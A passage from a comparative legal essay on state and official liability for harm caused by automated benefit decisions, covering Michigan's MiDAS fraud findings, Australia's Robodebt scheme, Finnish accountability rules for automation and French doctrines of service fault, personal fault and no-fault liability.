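The Supreme Court developed a two-step test for this exception in *Berkovitz* (1988) and *Gaubert* (1991). A court first asks whether the employee had a choice, and the exception does not apply if a statute or regulation prescribed exactly what to do. If there was a choice, the exception applies only if it was the kind that involves policy considerations, such as weighing safety against cost. The aim is to keep judges from second-guessing policy through tort suits. Code that misapplies a fixed income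 limit should fall outside the exception, while a decision about how many false positives to accept probably falls within it.

A claimant who gets past the exception must still point to a comparable situation in which a private person would be liable, which is difficult because private persons do not run public benefit schemes. Suing officials under the constitution is not much easier. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the Supreme Court refused damages to people who had wrongly lost disability benefits, because Congress had set up an elaborate appeals process. According to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022), the Court's decision in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) all but ended such claims unless Congress specifically authorises them.

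della Cananea and Caranta (2020), in *The Tort Liability of Public Authorities in European Law*, asked national experts to solve the same invented cases under their own law. The table does something similar for one case. A woman meets every condition for a benefit, but software stops it because of a faulty record, and no official looks at her case. She later gets the benefit back and wants another €1,500 for the losses that the stop caused her.

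| Law | What she must show | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Unlawful decision, causation, loss | Proving the loss | She recovers what she can prove |
| Netherlands | Annulled decision, causation, loss | Proving the loss | She recovers what she can prove |
| England | A tort, usually negligence | No duty of care | Nothing, unless the agency volunteers |
| Germany | Negligent breach of a duty owed to her | Finding a negligent person behind the software | Uncertain |
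| EU | Sufficiently serious breach of a right under EU law | Most benefits rest on national law | Good prospects if EU law applies |
| US (federal) | A tort with a private equivalent, outside the discretionary-function exception | No private equivalent | Probably nothing |

### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

American states have their own immunities. The Supreme Court also held in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989) that states cannot be sued for damages under section 1983, the federal statute that allows suits for violations of constitutional rights. So when Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, some of them sued the agency in state court, while others sued officials and contractors in federal court.

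The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went into service in October 2013. The agency wanted it to handle as much of the claims process as possible, and until August 2015 that included deciding who had committed fraud. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, describes a process in which no human took part. Judge Batchelder's dissent in the same court's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) gives more detail.

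A case began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS compared benefits with wages. The wage data covered whole quarters, so the program spread the income evenly over 13 weeks. If a woman received benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March, the program credited her with $100 for every week of the quarter and treated the January payments as improper.

The program then sent her a questionnaire that did not mention fraud. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information, but the program ignored the answer "no". Another was why she believed she was entitled to benefits, and none of the eight answers she could choose from was that she had met the conditions. If she ticked "I needed the money", or did not reply within ten days, the program recorded fraud. Investigators from the US Department of Labor found that most of the automatic fraud findings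 were against people who had not replied.

Many people had no reason to expect a letter. MiDAS searched six years of records and sent notices to old postal addresses or to online accounts that people no longer opened. Thousands of letters came back undelivered. State auditors found that the agency had left more than 90% of calls to its information line unanswered.

The agency demanded the benefit back, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest of 1% a month. Batchelder calculates that a $400 benefit would become a debt of $3,232 after four years. The agency collected these debts from wages and tax refunds, and its operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS. This comes close to misaligned behaviour, because the system was good at producing debts but barely examined intent, without which an overpayment was not fraud.

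### How often it was wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known error rate, 93%, from a first state review, though Batchelder notes that people have since questioned it. A fuller review by the State of Michigan in 2017 covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made on its own. In all, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and the state refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

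These totals imply that the reviewers also reversed roughly 44% of the findings in which staff had taken part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported an interim figure of 47.5% and linked 72% of those reversals to averaged quarterly wages. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but staff who started from the program's calculations were still wrong almost half the time. A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money, because some claimants had been overpaid through an honest mistake.

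### Bauserman: suing the state

Grant Bauserman received unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and told him he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings void, and it then returned his money.

He argued that the agency had taken his property without due process of law, which the Michigan constitution forbids. The agency's main defences were that he had sued too late, that he could not claim damages because the unemployment statute already gave him a way to appeal, and that under the separation of powers only the legislature could create a right to damages. Much of the agency's case concerned the separation of powers, according to the Michigan Association for Justice (2021), which filed a brief against the agency.

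The state's Supreme Court first considered whether the six-month limit for claims began with the fraud notice or with the loss of property. In 2019 it chose the loss of property. The claims of Bauserman and another plaintiff, Teddy Broe, were therefore in time, but a third man's was still too late.

In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices allowed the claim for damages. They held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of the state constitution unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. An appeal about benefits was not an adequate remedy, because the plaintiffs were complaining about how the agency had used MiDAS to take their property. The majority also held that the state can be liable for its agents'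 actions even when they were not following an official policy.

Justice Viviano dissented, arguing that courts may stop unconstitutional conduct but must leave damages to the legislature. The majority replied that a right without a remedy is only a voluntary obligation. This answers the agency's position well, but the ruling decided only whether the plaintiffs could sue. The court assumed that their allegations were true, and no trial followed.

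The two sides announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024. The agency has said that computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves. The 2019 ruling on time limits reduced the number further, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024) reports that just over 3,000 people were due to receive money. That was about 8% of the people wrongly accused, although many of the others had received refunds or had never paid anything. The judge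 congratulated the lawyers on a "100 percent settlement or better" for those they could represent, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

### Cahoo: suing the officials

Patti Cahoo learned that she supposedly owed $34,475 when she checked her credit report before filing for bankruptcy. In 2017, she and others sued nineteen agency staff and three contractors in federal court. By 2021, only two officials remained as defendants: Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, and Stephen Geskey, who led its policy group.

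They denied causing any injury and claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established in law, so that they had fair warning. Moffett-Massey said that staff had studied the federal rules and found no ban on automatic decisions. Geskey testified that he had advised against the automatic fraud findings and that the agency had ignored him. In September 2015, a Labor Department administrator told Moffett-Massey that an automated system may not determine fraud, but the agency had already switched that function off.

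The Sixth Circuit refused the officials immunity in 2019 because the plaintiffs had alleged that the agency cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. Since 1970, the US Supreme Court had required a hearing before stopping welfare payments. By 2023, the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them. The agency had sent them notices, allowed 30 days for a protest, and taken their money only months or years later. The majority found no earlier case that clearly condemned this procedure, so it granted both officials immunity from trial. It added that it would have ruled the same way if staff had done the work instead of MiDAS.

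Batchelder argued that the harm occurred when the agency declared the plaintiffs guilty, and that a jury should decide whether they had had a fair chance to respond. Her argument is more convincing about people like Cahoo, since an appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the decision. But the majority had the strong answer that nobody had produced evidence linking these two officials to the undelivered letters. So many people had worked on MiDAS that few of its defects were clearly one person's doing.

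The trial court had also refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. Their complaint depended partly on who had actually received notice, and that differed from person to person.

### Cahoo: suing the vendors

Two of the contractors were still in the case in 2021. CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency and managed the project, and FAST Enterprises had built most of the system. Both argued that the agency was to blame because it had the final say. FAST added that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, and that MiDAS was not a "person" the plaintiffs could sue under section 1983.

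The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected these arguments in its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency had relied on CSG's expertise to write the tender, which required software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". CSG had also recommended spreading earnings evenly when there was no better information. The agency did not follow CSG's suggestion to make clear on the questionnaire that it concerned fraud. The judge concluded that a jury could find that the agency's wrong decisions were a foreseeable result of CSG's advice.

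He found FAST's argument about control stronger, because FAST may have had little influence over policy. But FAST had designed the letter templates and agreed to ensure that they met federal and state delivery requirements, and witnesses disagreed about whether its staff had helped write the letters. The good-faith defence failed because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims, and a program is not a representative. The appeals court had already responded in 2019 to the point that MiDAS is not a person, remarking that it "did not create itself".

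Private companies are liable under section 1983 only if they acted on behalf of the state. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enters. LLC*, the court ruled in 2018 that both contractors had done so, but they contested this again after the exchange of evidence. No jury considered their role. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that they settled in January 2024.

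### Whether the case for filters holds at scale

Defenders of these rules worry about public budgets and officials' freedom to use their judgement. Taxpayers fund any damages, and an agency can't spend that money on services. Judges who award damages for policy choices also gain influence over government spending. An official who fears a lawsuit may delay or refuse to decide, although evidence is needed to show how often this happens. Appeals also correct many mistakes more cheaply than lawsuits do.

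The argument for protecting judgement is strongest for someone who must act quickly on poor information, such as an officer monitoring a terrorism suspect. The people who planned MiDAS had two years and professional advisers. If fear of liability had made them more cautious, they might have tested the averaging method on a few hundred old cases first, and the delay would have been worth it. Once the system was running, it applied the same rule to everyone, which left little individual judgement to protect.

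Some design choices involve policy. An agency must decide how much fraud to accept to spare innocent people, and judges have no special skill at setting that balance. Averaging someone's quarterly wages, however, is a factual error about when she earned the money. There is little reason to protect that error from liability just because someone made it while designing a system instead of while handling a file.

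The budget argument is stronger at scale, because a single error can suddenly produce thousands of claims. In the earlier example, 2,000 people lose €3 million between them. A legislature might reasonably spread the payments over time or create a simpler compensation scheme. In *Bauserman*, Justice Welch pointed out that legislatures can manage their exposure by providing an adequate remedy themselves. But if the law blocks the claims without providing another remedy, 2,000 people who depend on benefits have to bear the €3 million loss.

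Appeals work badly when a system makes the same mistake thousands of times and many victims don't know about it. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the MiDAS fraud findings, about 7%. Roughly 44,000 wrong findings stood until the state reviewed them itself.

Repeated errors affect these rules differently. If an agency carries on after hundreds of its decisions have been reversed, claimants can more easily prove gross fault or a serious breach of EU law. Qualified immunity is harder to overcome when a system is new, because there may be no earlier case like it, and a settlement doesn't create one. The number of victims makes little difference to the English duty of care, because an agency that owes no duty to one claimant owes none to others in the same position.

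## Personal fault: what an official's own wrongdoing adds

In common-law countries such as England and Australia, an official's personal fault can determine whether the victim gets any compensation. An English benefit claimant who cannot sue the agency for negligence, for example, may still have a claim if an official knew that the agency was breaking the law, because that official commits a wrong of his own. French law also treats some wrongdoing as the official's own, but victims there rarely depend on it, since an unlawful decision already gives them a claim against the agency. Personal fault in France mainly determines whether the official has to repay the state.

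### How French courts recognise a personal fault

The jurist Laferrière wrote that a service fault shows an administrator who is more or less prone to error, while a personal fault shows the man himself, with his weaknesses and passions. A caseworker who mistypes a claimant's income therefore commits a service fault, however much harm follows. If he enters a false figure to stop his ex-wife's benefit, he commits a personal fault.

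Misconduct at work can also be a personal fault without any private motive, but only if it is very serious. Guillaumin's *La responsabilité administrative* reproduces a 2008 ruling in which the Conseil d'État held that a primary-school teacher had committed a personal fault by slapping and hitting some fifteen pupils over two years, although he did so in class. A 2002 ruling concerned Maurice Papon, a senior official in the Gironde prefecture during the German occupation, who had helped to arrest and intern Jews before their deportation to Auschwitz. Papon said that he had followed orders, but the Conseil d'État replied that he had agreed to take charge of the prefecture's office for Jewish affairs when his post did not require it, and had acted on his own initiative, ahead of his superiors' instructions.

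Software projects rarely involve anything comparable. An official who approves a badly tested program has probably committed a service fault, even if the program harms thousands of people.

### Suing the state for what its official did

French courts at first treated service fault and personal fault as alternatives, so a victim of a personal fault had to sue the official, who might have no money. The Conseil d'État changed this in two steps.

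In *Anguet* (1911), a man went to a Paris post office to cash a money order. Staff had closed the public exit early, so he had to leave through the employees' area, where postal workers threw him out so roughly that he broke his leg. The assault was the workers' personal fault, but he would not have been there if the post office had kept the public exit open. The Conseil d'État held the state liable because the service had worked badly, even though the workers might also be personally liable.

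*Lemonnier* (1918) went further by allowing a single failure to make both the official and the public body liable. At a village fête, a bullet fired at targets floating on a river hit Mrs Lemonnier as she walked along the far bank. The mayor had learned earlier that day that bullets were reaching the path and had not done enough about it. An ordinary court held him personally at fault. Léon Blum, advising the Conseil d'État, argued that even if the fault could be separated from the service, the service could not be separated from the fault. The Conseil d'État ruled that she could sue the commune as well, though she could not be compensated twice for the same loss.

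Since *Mimeur* (1949), victims can also claim from the administration for personal faults committed outside working duties, if the faults have some link with the service. An example is a driver who crashes an army lorry after leaving his route. The caseworker's ex-wife can therefore claim from the agency, whatever his means, because he used its system to stop her benefit.

### Recovering the money from the official

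These rulings helped victims, but from 1924 the state could not make officials reimburse it, so an official who had behaved disgracefully might pay nothing if the victim chose to sue the state. The Conseil d'État changed this in *Laruelle* (1951), holding that officials must repay the state for personal faults, though they still owe it nothing for service faults. Laruelle, a soldier, had taken an army car for his own use and hit a pedestrian, and the state had compensated her because the army controlled its vehicles poorly. He had to repay the full amount and could not blame the poor controls, because he had tricked the guard into letting him take the car.

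When both the official and the agency are at fault, the court divides the cost between them. In *Delville*, a drunk driver had crashed a state lorry with bad brakes, and he and the state each bore half. Under the Papon ruling, the agency must cover whatever a court has ordered the official to pay if the harm came only from a service fault, and nothing if it came only from a personal fault. If both faults contributed, the administrative court divides the cost according to how serious each was. Papon owed €719,559 to the civil parties at his trial, and the state had to bear half, because the French administration had set up the internment camp and the files on Jews independently of him.

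The state may also seek recourse after settling out of court, as it did against the violent teacher. It had paid €7,622 to the parents of two pupils and demanded the whole sum from him. The Conseil d'État made its own estimate of the harm and set his share at €3,000. An agency that settles generously therefore may not recover the full amount from the official.

Suppose the caseworker's ex-wife loses €1,500. The agency pays her and claims the money from him. If the agency let staff alter records without a second check, he might persuade a court to make it bear part of the loss. That argument would probably fail if he had deceived a colleague into approving the change, as Laruelle deceived the guard.

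### The four elements of misfeasance

The common-law tort of misfeasance in public office looks at what the official knew. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of Australia's Federal Court lists four elements and warns that they are "not easily made out":

1. The act was beyond the official's legal power, and so invalid.
2. A public officer did it while purporting to carry out public duties.
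3. The officer knew that it was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to that, and also intended harm, knew that harm was likely, or was recklessly indifferent to the risk.
4. The act caused the claimant damage.

Reckless indifference roughly means seeing a real risk and going ahead without caring. An official who honestly misreads a statute isn't liable, however foolish the mistake. An official who knowingly applies an unlawful rule to save his department money fits the third element well, but a French court might find only a service fault because he gained nothing himself.

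In *Northern Territory v Mengel* (1995), the High Court of Australia observed that liability for misfeasance in public office is ordinarily personal unless the official had actual authority for what he did. To recover from the state, a claimant must therefore also show that it is legally responsible for the official's conduct. One way is through vicarious liability, an employer's duty to pay for wrongs its employees commit in their work.

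### How averaging created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's federal government, the Commonwealth, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, took people's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over a period, often a whole year. It then compared this average with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked them to explain the difference, and if they did not, it recorded a debt. Spreading income evenly was the same mistake that MiDAS made with quarterly wages.

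A simplified example shows what went wrong. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight. Claimants can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents until it reaches zero. Two women each earn $26,000 in a year and report their earnings correctly. The first works every other fortnight, earning $2,000 each time, and claims the benefit all year. The second earns $2,000 every fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit only in the second half.

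| | Works every other fortnight | Works for half the year, then claims |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit correctly paid | 13 × $600 = $7,800 | 13 × $600 = $7,800 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on that average | $150 a fortnight | $150 a fortnight |
| Total due over the fortnights claimed | 26 × $150 = $3,900 | 13 × $150 = $1,950 |
| False debt | $3,900 | $5,850 |

Neither woman owes anything. The first appears to owe money because averaging moves half of her earnings from the fortnights when she earned $2,000 into those when she earned nothing, while her real benefit could not fall below zero in the $2,000 fortnights. The second appears to owe money because averaging assigns wages from before her claim to the months when she was unemployed. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns exactly $1,000 every fortnight.

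Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. If someone earns $200 one fortnight and nothing the next, her payment should fall by $50 every second fortnight, yet her average of $100 implies no reduction. But the scheme's purpose was to find overpayments, so these errors did not offset the ones against claimants.

Professor Whiteford analysed data from the years of the Robodebt scheme and found that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings, and that many people received benefits for only part of the year (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, ANU Reporter).

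According to Beach's judgment, the Commonwealth asserted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. It collected about $751 million from some 381,000 of them by cutting later benefits and taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts. One person it pursued, Felicity de Somerville, was a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave. She lost $11,500 from her account overnight in 2017 although she had agreed to a payment plan, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

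### What officials knew, and when

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, officials advised ministers in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, the Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. It claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same, and did not mention averaging. The Cabinet approved a package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

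The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains part of this reversal. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, always knew that automatic averaging would be central to the scheme, but he told colleagues at Social Services that the scheme would not use it. According to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, he presented averaging as a last resort after manual checks. His department expected 867,000 interventions over three years but had staff to investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, so manual checks could have covered only about a tenth of the interventions.

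By early 2017 the scheme's defects were widely known. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had opened an inquiry. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, misled him by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of a reply. She also suggested that the advice concerned a different proposal. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years, although tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts.

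### Two settlements and no trial

Six people came to represent the victims in a class action that began on 19 November 2019. They first claimed restitution, the return of money the Commonwealth had no right to take. Restitution doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, but it doesn't compensate for distress. For that they claimed negligence, which required them to establish a duty of care. They also alleged that the Commonwealth had known it was acting unlawfully, and asked for extra damages on that ground. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about $112 million, which went to people from whom the government had collected averaged debts.

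The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a claim that named officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2024 two members of the class asked for permission to appeal against the first settlement so that they could bring a misfeasance claim. The parties reached a new agreement in July 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026.

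The Commonwealth was the only defendant and will pay the whole sum of up to $548.5 million: $475 million in compensation, $60 million to administer the payments and $13.5 million in legal costs. This is in addition to the first $112 million.

The misfeasance claim never went to trial. It concerned the holders of five senior posts: the secretary, a deputy secretary, the general manager for business integrity and the chief counsel at Human Services, and a deputy secretary at Social Services. Beach thought a trial would have depended mainly on what these officials knew and on the exact scope of the tort. He thought the claim was stronger for the years after 2017, when the problems were known. He had little doubt that the Commonwealth would have been liable for any misfeasance by its officials, because they had acted within their jobs, for the Commonwealth's benefit and with the approval of ministers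 and the Cabinet.

The misfeasance claim probably made the second settlement considerably larger, but nobody can say by how much. It gave the victims a basis for damages that did not depend on a duty of care, and it would have put the officials' knowledge at the centre of a public trial. But the politics had also changed since the first settlement. Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, announced the deal as attorney-general in a Labor government and blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies" of its Liberal predecessor. A government defending its own scheme might have fought harder.

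### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that Withnell and Wilson engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four did not. Those four were Morrison, two senior officials from Human Services and Social Services, and the former Human Services secretary Kathryn Campbell.

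The corruption findings do not establish misfeasance. Withnell deceived colleagues about averaging, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it possible that other officials had persuaded him by late February 2015 that the scheme needed no legislation. If so, he behaved dishonestly without knowing that the debts would be unlawful. A court would then have had to decide whether he was recklessly indifferent to whether they were lawful.

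Neither he nor Wilson will face prosecution over these findings. Both had made important admissions to the anti-corruption investigators. These investigators can compel people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against those people in a criminal trial. Without the admissions, the Commission saw reasonable doubt about what each of them had known. Such powers therefore help an inquiry find out what happened, but using them can mean that nobody is punished for it.

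A separate disciplinary inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Four who were still in the service received sanctions. Campbell and another former department head, Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches. The welfare organisation ACOSS noted that the commissioner could not punish them because they had already left. They must disclose the findings if they apply for government work again.

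The inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice on legislation had changed. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison says the anti-corruption findings clear him of misleading the Cabinet. According to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026), the Greens complained that the scheme's "architects" had escaped. By April 2026, all the investigations that followed the Royal Commission had ended.

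### Finland's search for a responsible official

Australia tried to work out who was responsible after the harm had occurred, whereas Finnish law requires agencies to settle much of this before they automate. Section 118 of the Finnish constitution makes each civil servant individually responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Someone harmed by an unlawful act can ask for the official to be punished and for damages from the official or the public body.

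This was a problem for agencies whose software issued decisions without any official involved. The immigration service proposed making the manager of the service responsible for all of these decisions, while the tax authority assigned responsibility to "process owners". *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) reports that parliament's Constitutional Law Committee rejected the immigration service's proposal as formal and artificial, and that the Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's arrangement on similar grounds. A manager who has never seen the program's rules, and could not have corrected them, has only formal responsibility for its decisions.

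Legislation that parliament passed in 2023 divides responsibility by task. An agency may fully automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement or a human has already made that judgement. The software must follow rules that people have written, so a system that learns its rules from data may assist an official but can't issue the decision. The agency must test the software, check the quality of the results and document the rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful. It must also record who is responsible for preparing, approving and checking the system. Public-sector employees who do this work but aren't civil servants face the same criminal liability as civil servants.

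The records also protect staff by showing, after a scandal, who was responsible for which tasks. But this law mainly concerns criminal and official accountability, and it doesn't increase compensation. It also works best for rules that someone can write down and check. Mäntylä and colleagues point out that choosing and wording the rules can involve hidden judgements, so even separating routine cases from those that need individual consideration may be hard.

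### Designer, approver and signatory

Suppose an analyst designs an averaging rule, honestly believing that the law allows it. A department lawyer knows that it does not, but her advice never reaches the analyst. The head of the department approves the program after reading a summary that omits her advice. A clerk then signs the resulting demands. In France, a victim can claim for service fault without knowing any of this.

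An Australian victim who relies on misfeasance has a much harder task. The analyst and the clerk didn't know that the rule was unlawful. The lawyer knew, but it may be hard to show that anything she did caused the debts. The head is the most promising target, if the victim can prove that he suspected a legal problem and chose not to ask. The victim can't combine the lawyer's knowledge with the clerk's signature and treat the two as one dishonest official. The more an agency divides up the work, the easier it is for everyone involved to be honestly mistaken about some part of it.

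The clerk who signs a decision is the easiest person to identify, since her name is on the letter. If one clerk signed all 100,000 decisions in the first section's example, working eight-hour days for 220 days a year, she would have about a minute for each, too little to check them meaningfully. French law protects her fairly well, because working at the pace her agency has set is hardly a personal fault, and the agency must cover her if a victim sues her over a service fault. The Finnish rules protect her less clearly. When software only assists, the official who signs remains individually responsible for her decision, so an agency could have an official sign, in name only, decisions that the software really makes.

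The formal findings on Robodebt do not support the fear that junior staff will take the blame, since Withnell and Wilson were both senior. There is more merit in the complaint that findings against two people make a failure involving two departments and the Cabinet look like the work of a few dishonest individuals. SBS reports that the disciplinary inquiry did not hold any one person wholly to blame. Concentrating on the worst conduct can also distract from ordinary failings that did as much damage, such as leaving the department's legal team out of the scheme's development.

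### Knowing illegality and honest mistakes

Personal liability should deter knowing illegality better than it deters mistakes. An official who knows that a program breaks the law can stop taking part, or at least object in writing. This may harm his career, but it takes no special skill, and the threat of personal ruin gives him a strong reason to do it. An official who is trying to design a good program can't choose to make no mistakes. If he had to pay for every mistake, he might block even systems that make fewer errors than the staff they replace.

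The size of the harm makes this worse. An official on €60,000 a year would need fifty years' gross salary to pay for the €3 million loss in the earlier example. Once a bill is large enough to bankrupt an official, a larger one is no more of a deterrent, so personal liability can't make an official take more care over a system that affects 20,000 people than over one that affects 2,000. The victims would also go largely uncompensated unless the state paid.

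A rule that punishes officials for what they knew gives them a reason not to find out. The Royal Commission found that the chief counsel at Human Services did not advise executives to get outside legal advice "because she knew that such advice was unwanted by them", according to Lawyers Weekly's *Lawyer at centre of compromised robodebt legal team resigns*. She was among the four people whom the anti-corruption investigation cleared of corrupt conduct. The tort covers reckless indifference partly to deal with deliberate ignorance, but a claimant still has to prove that the official saw the risk.

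For this reason, misfeasance fits the decision to keep a system running better than the decision to launch it. At first, nobody may know that a learned model stops benefits unlawfully or treats one group worse. Repeated reversals of its decisions make knowledge easier to prove, just as they make gross fault easier to prove, but a victim would still need to show that these warnings reached the manager in charge. That would be much easier if the agency required a named person to read every reversal and record whether the system should continue, much as Finnish law requires agencies to name the people who check quality.

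Misfeasance was already an established tort in 2015 and did not prevent Robodebt. This alone is weak evidence about its deterrent effect, because any schemes that officials abandoned for fear of being sued would have had no victims. But Information Age reports that the anti-corruption investigation concluded that, with independent legal advice, the scheme would very likely have been approved only after a change in the law, if at all. Obtaining that advice would have cost very little and required no proof of what an official was thinking.

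## No-fault liability: paying for risks and unequal burdens

An automated system can harm people even when everyone who built, bought and used it did their job properly. The baker whose shop closed and the innocent parent whom a tool lawfully selected for investigation may be such victims. Even without fault, French courts can order the state to pay if it exposed people to an unusual danger, or if it left a few of them with a heavy loss for the sake of everyone else. Fault remains the rule, but the Revue générale du droit describes no-fault liability as less and less exceptional.

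### Dangers the state creates

Liability for risk began with a factory accident. In 1892 a splinter of metal struck Cames, a worker at the state arsenal in Tarbes, and he lost the use of his left hand. Neither he nor the arsenal had done anything wrong. In *Cames* (1895) the Conseil d'État made the state compensate him, on the principle that an employer should be liable for the dangers of the work it assigns. Public employees now have their own statutory scheme, according to a table of case law from Université Paris 1, and the principle still covers outsiders who help a public service at its request. If a town asked a resident to help test a driverless shuttle and the shuttle ran her over, she could probably rely on this principle.

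The courts then extended the idea to neighbours. On 4 March 1916, a fort just north of Paris where the army stored grenades blew up. In *Regnault-Desroziers* (1919), the Conseil d'État based the state's liability on the exceptional risk to the neighbourhood, although it could have found fault in keeping so many explosives near people's homes. A commentary from the time, republished as *Conditions et limites de la responsabilite pour risque* (2014), observes that this wording changes nothing if the army was careless, since the state pays either way. It matters when a store explodes by pure accident or after a criminal attack.

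A method can also create the danger. In *Thouzellier* (1956), young offenders slipped away from a supervised outing and committed a burglary. The state had to pay because their institution's open methods, meant to prepare them for ordinary life, exposed the neighbours to a special risk. The same reasoning would apply quite easily to software. Suppose a prison service uses a risk score to choose who gets weekend leave, and a man with a low score burgles a shop. The shopkeeper should not have to show that the score was wrong, because the danger came from letting offenders out, however the service chose them.

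The shopkeeper is a third party, and Melleray (2009), in *Les arrêts GIE Axa Courtage et Gardedieu remettent-ils en cause les cadres*, explains that this ground exists mainly for third parties. Most victims of automated decisions are users of the service, because they applied for a benefit or a permit. The Paris table shows that users cannot in principle rely on risk.

Hospital patients are an exception. In a 2003 ruling (no. 220437), the Conseil d'État held that a public hospital must compensate users for harm caused by the failure of the health products and equipment it uses, even if it committed no fault. The hospital can then seek recourse, for instance from the manufacturer. *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, the Conseil d'État's 2022 study, points out that this rule already covers AI built into medical equipment. A hospital must therefore pay if a surgical robot's software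 freezes during an operation and harms the patient, even though it does not guarantee that patients will recover.

The position is less clear when diagnostic software misses one tumour in twenty, as its maker said it would. A patient whose tumour is missed has suffered from an error, but perhaps not from a failure of the product, so she may have to prove fault.

### Whether data and software are dangerous enough

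Testard considers whether a large public database, which could do great damage if hacked, could be the modern equivalent of the grenades in *Regnault-Desroziers*. This would help victims because, as Melleray notes, the state can escape no-fault liability only by showing the victim's own fault or force majeure, an outside event that nobody could foresee or resist. It cannot escape by blaming a third party. An agency might therefore have to pay for a break-in that it had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

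Testard doubts that the risk is excessive, because security measures probably reduce it. He may be too trusting, since he also mentions cyberattacks that had just paralysed several French hospitals and endangered patients. But French courts apply a strict test of what counts as dangerous for this purpose. The Paris table lists tear gas among the things that do not qualify, most recently in a 2024 ruling, so a benefits database is unlikely to qualify either.

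Liability for risk fits decision-making software even less well. The case law developed around rare disasters, such as the explosion of a munitions store, which is unlikely but may kill dozens of people. A benefits tool with a 2% error rate is certain to harm people, most of them moderately. Judges would have to extend the case law considerably to cover such frequent, small losses.

Another possible basis is custody (*garde*), which does not require any special danger. In *GIE Axa Courtage* (2005), the Conseil d'État held the state liable without fault for harm that a child in its care had done to others, because the state had taken charge of organising and supervising the child's life. Testard wonders whether courts could extend this to things that a public body keeps, such as data. The Conseil d'État's study calls the agency the "keeper" of its AI system and compares its liability with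 the civil-law rules on damage done by things. But the comparison concerns wrong results that already count as faults, so it is weak support for a new no-fault rule.

### Losses the state imposes for everyone's benefit

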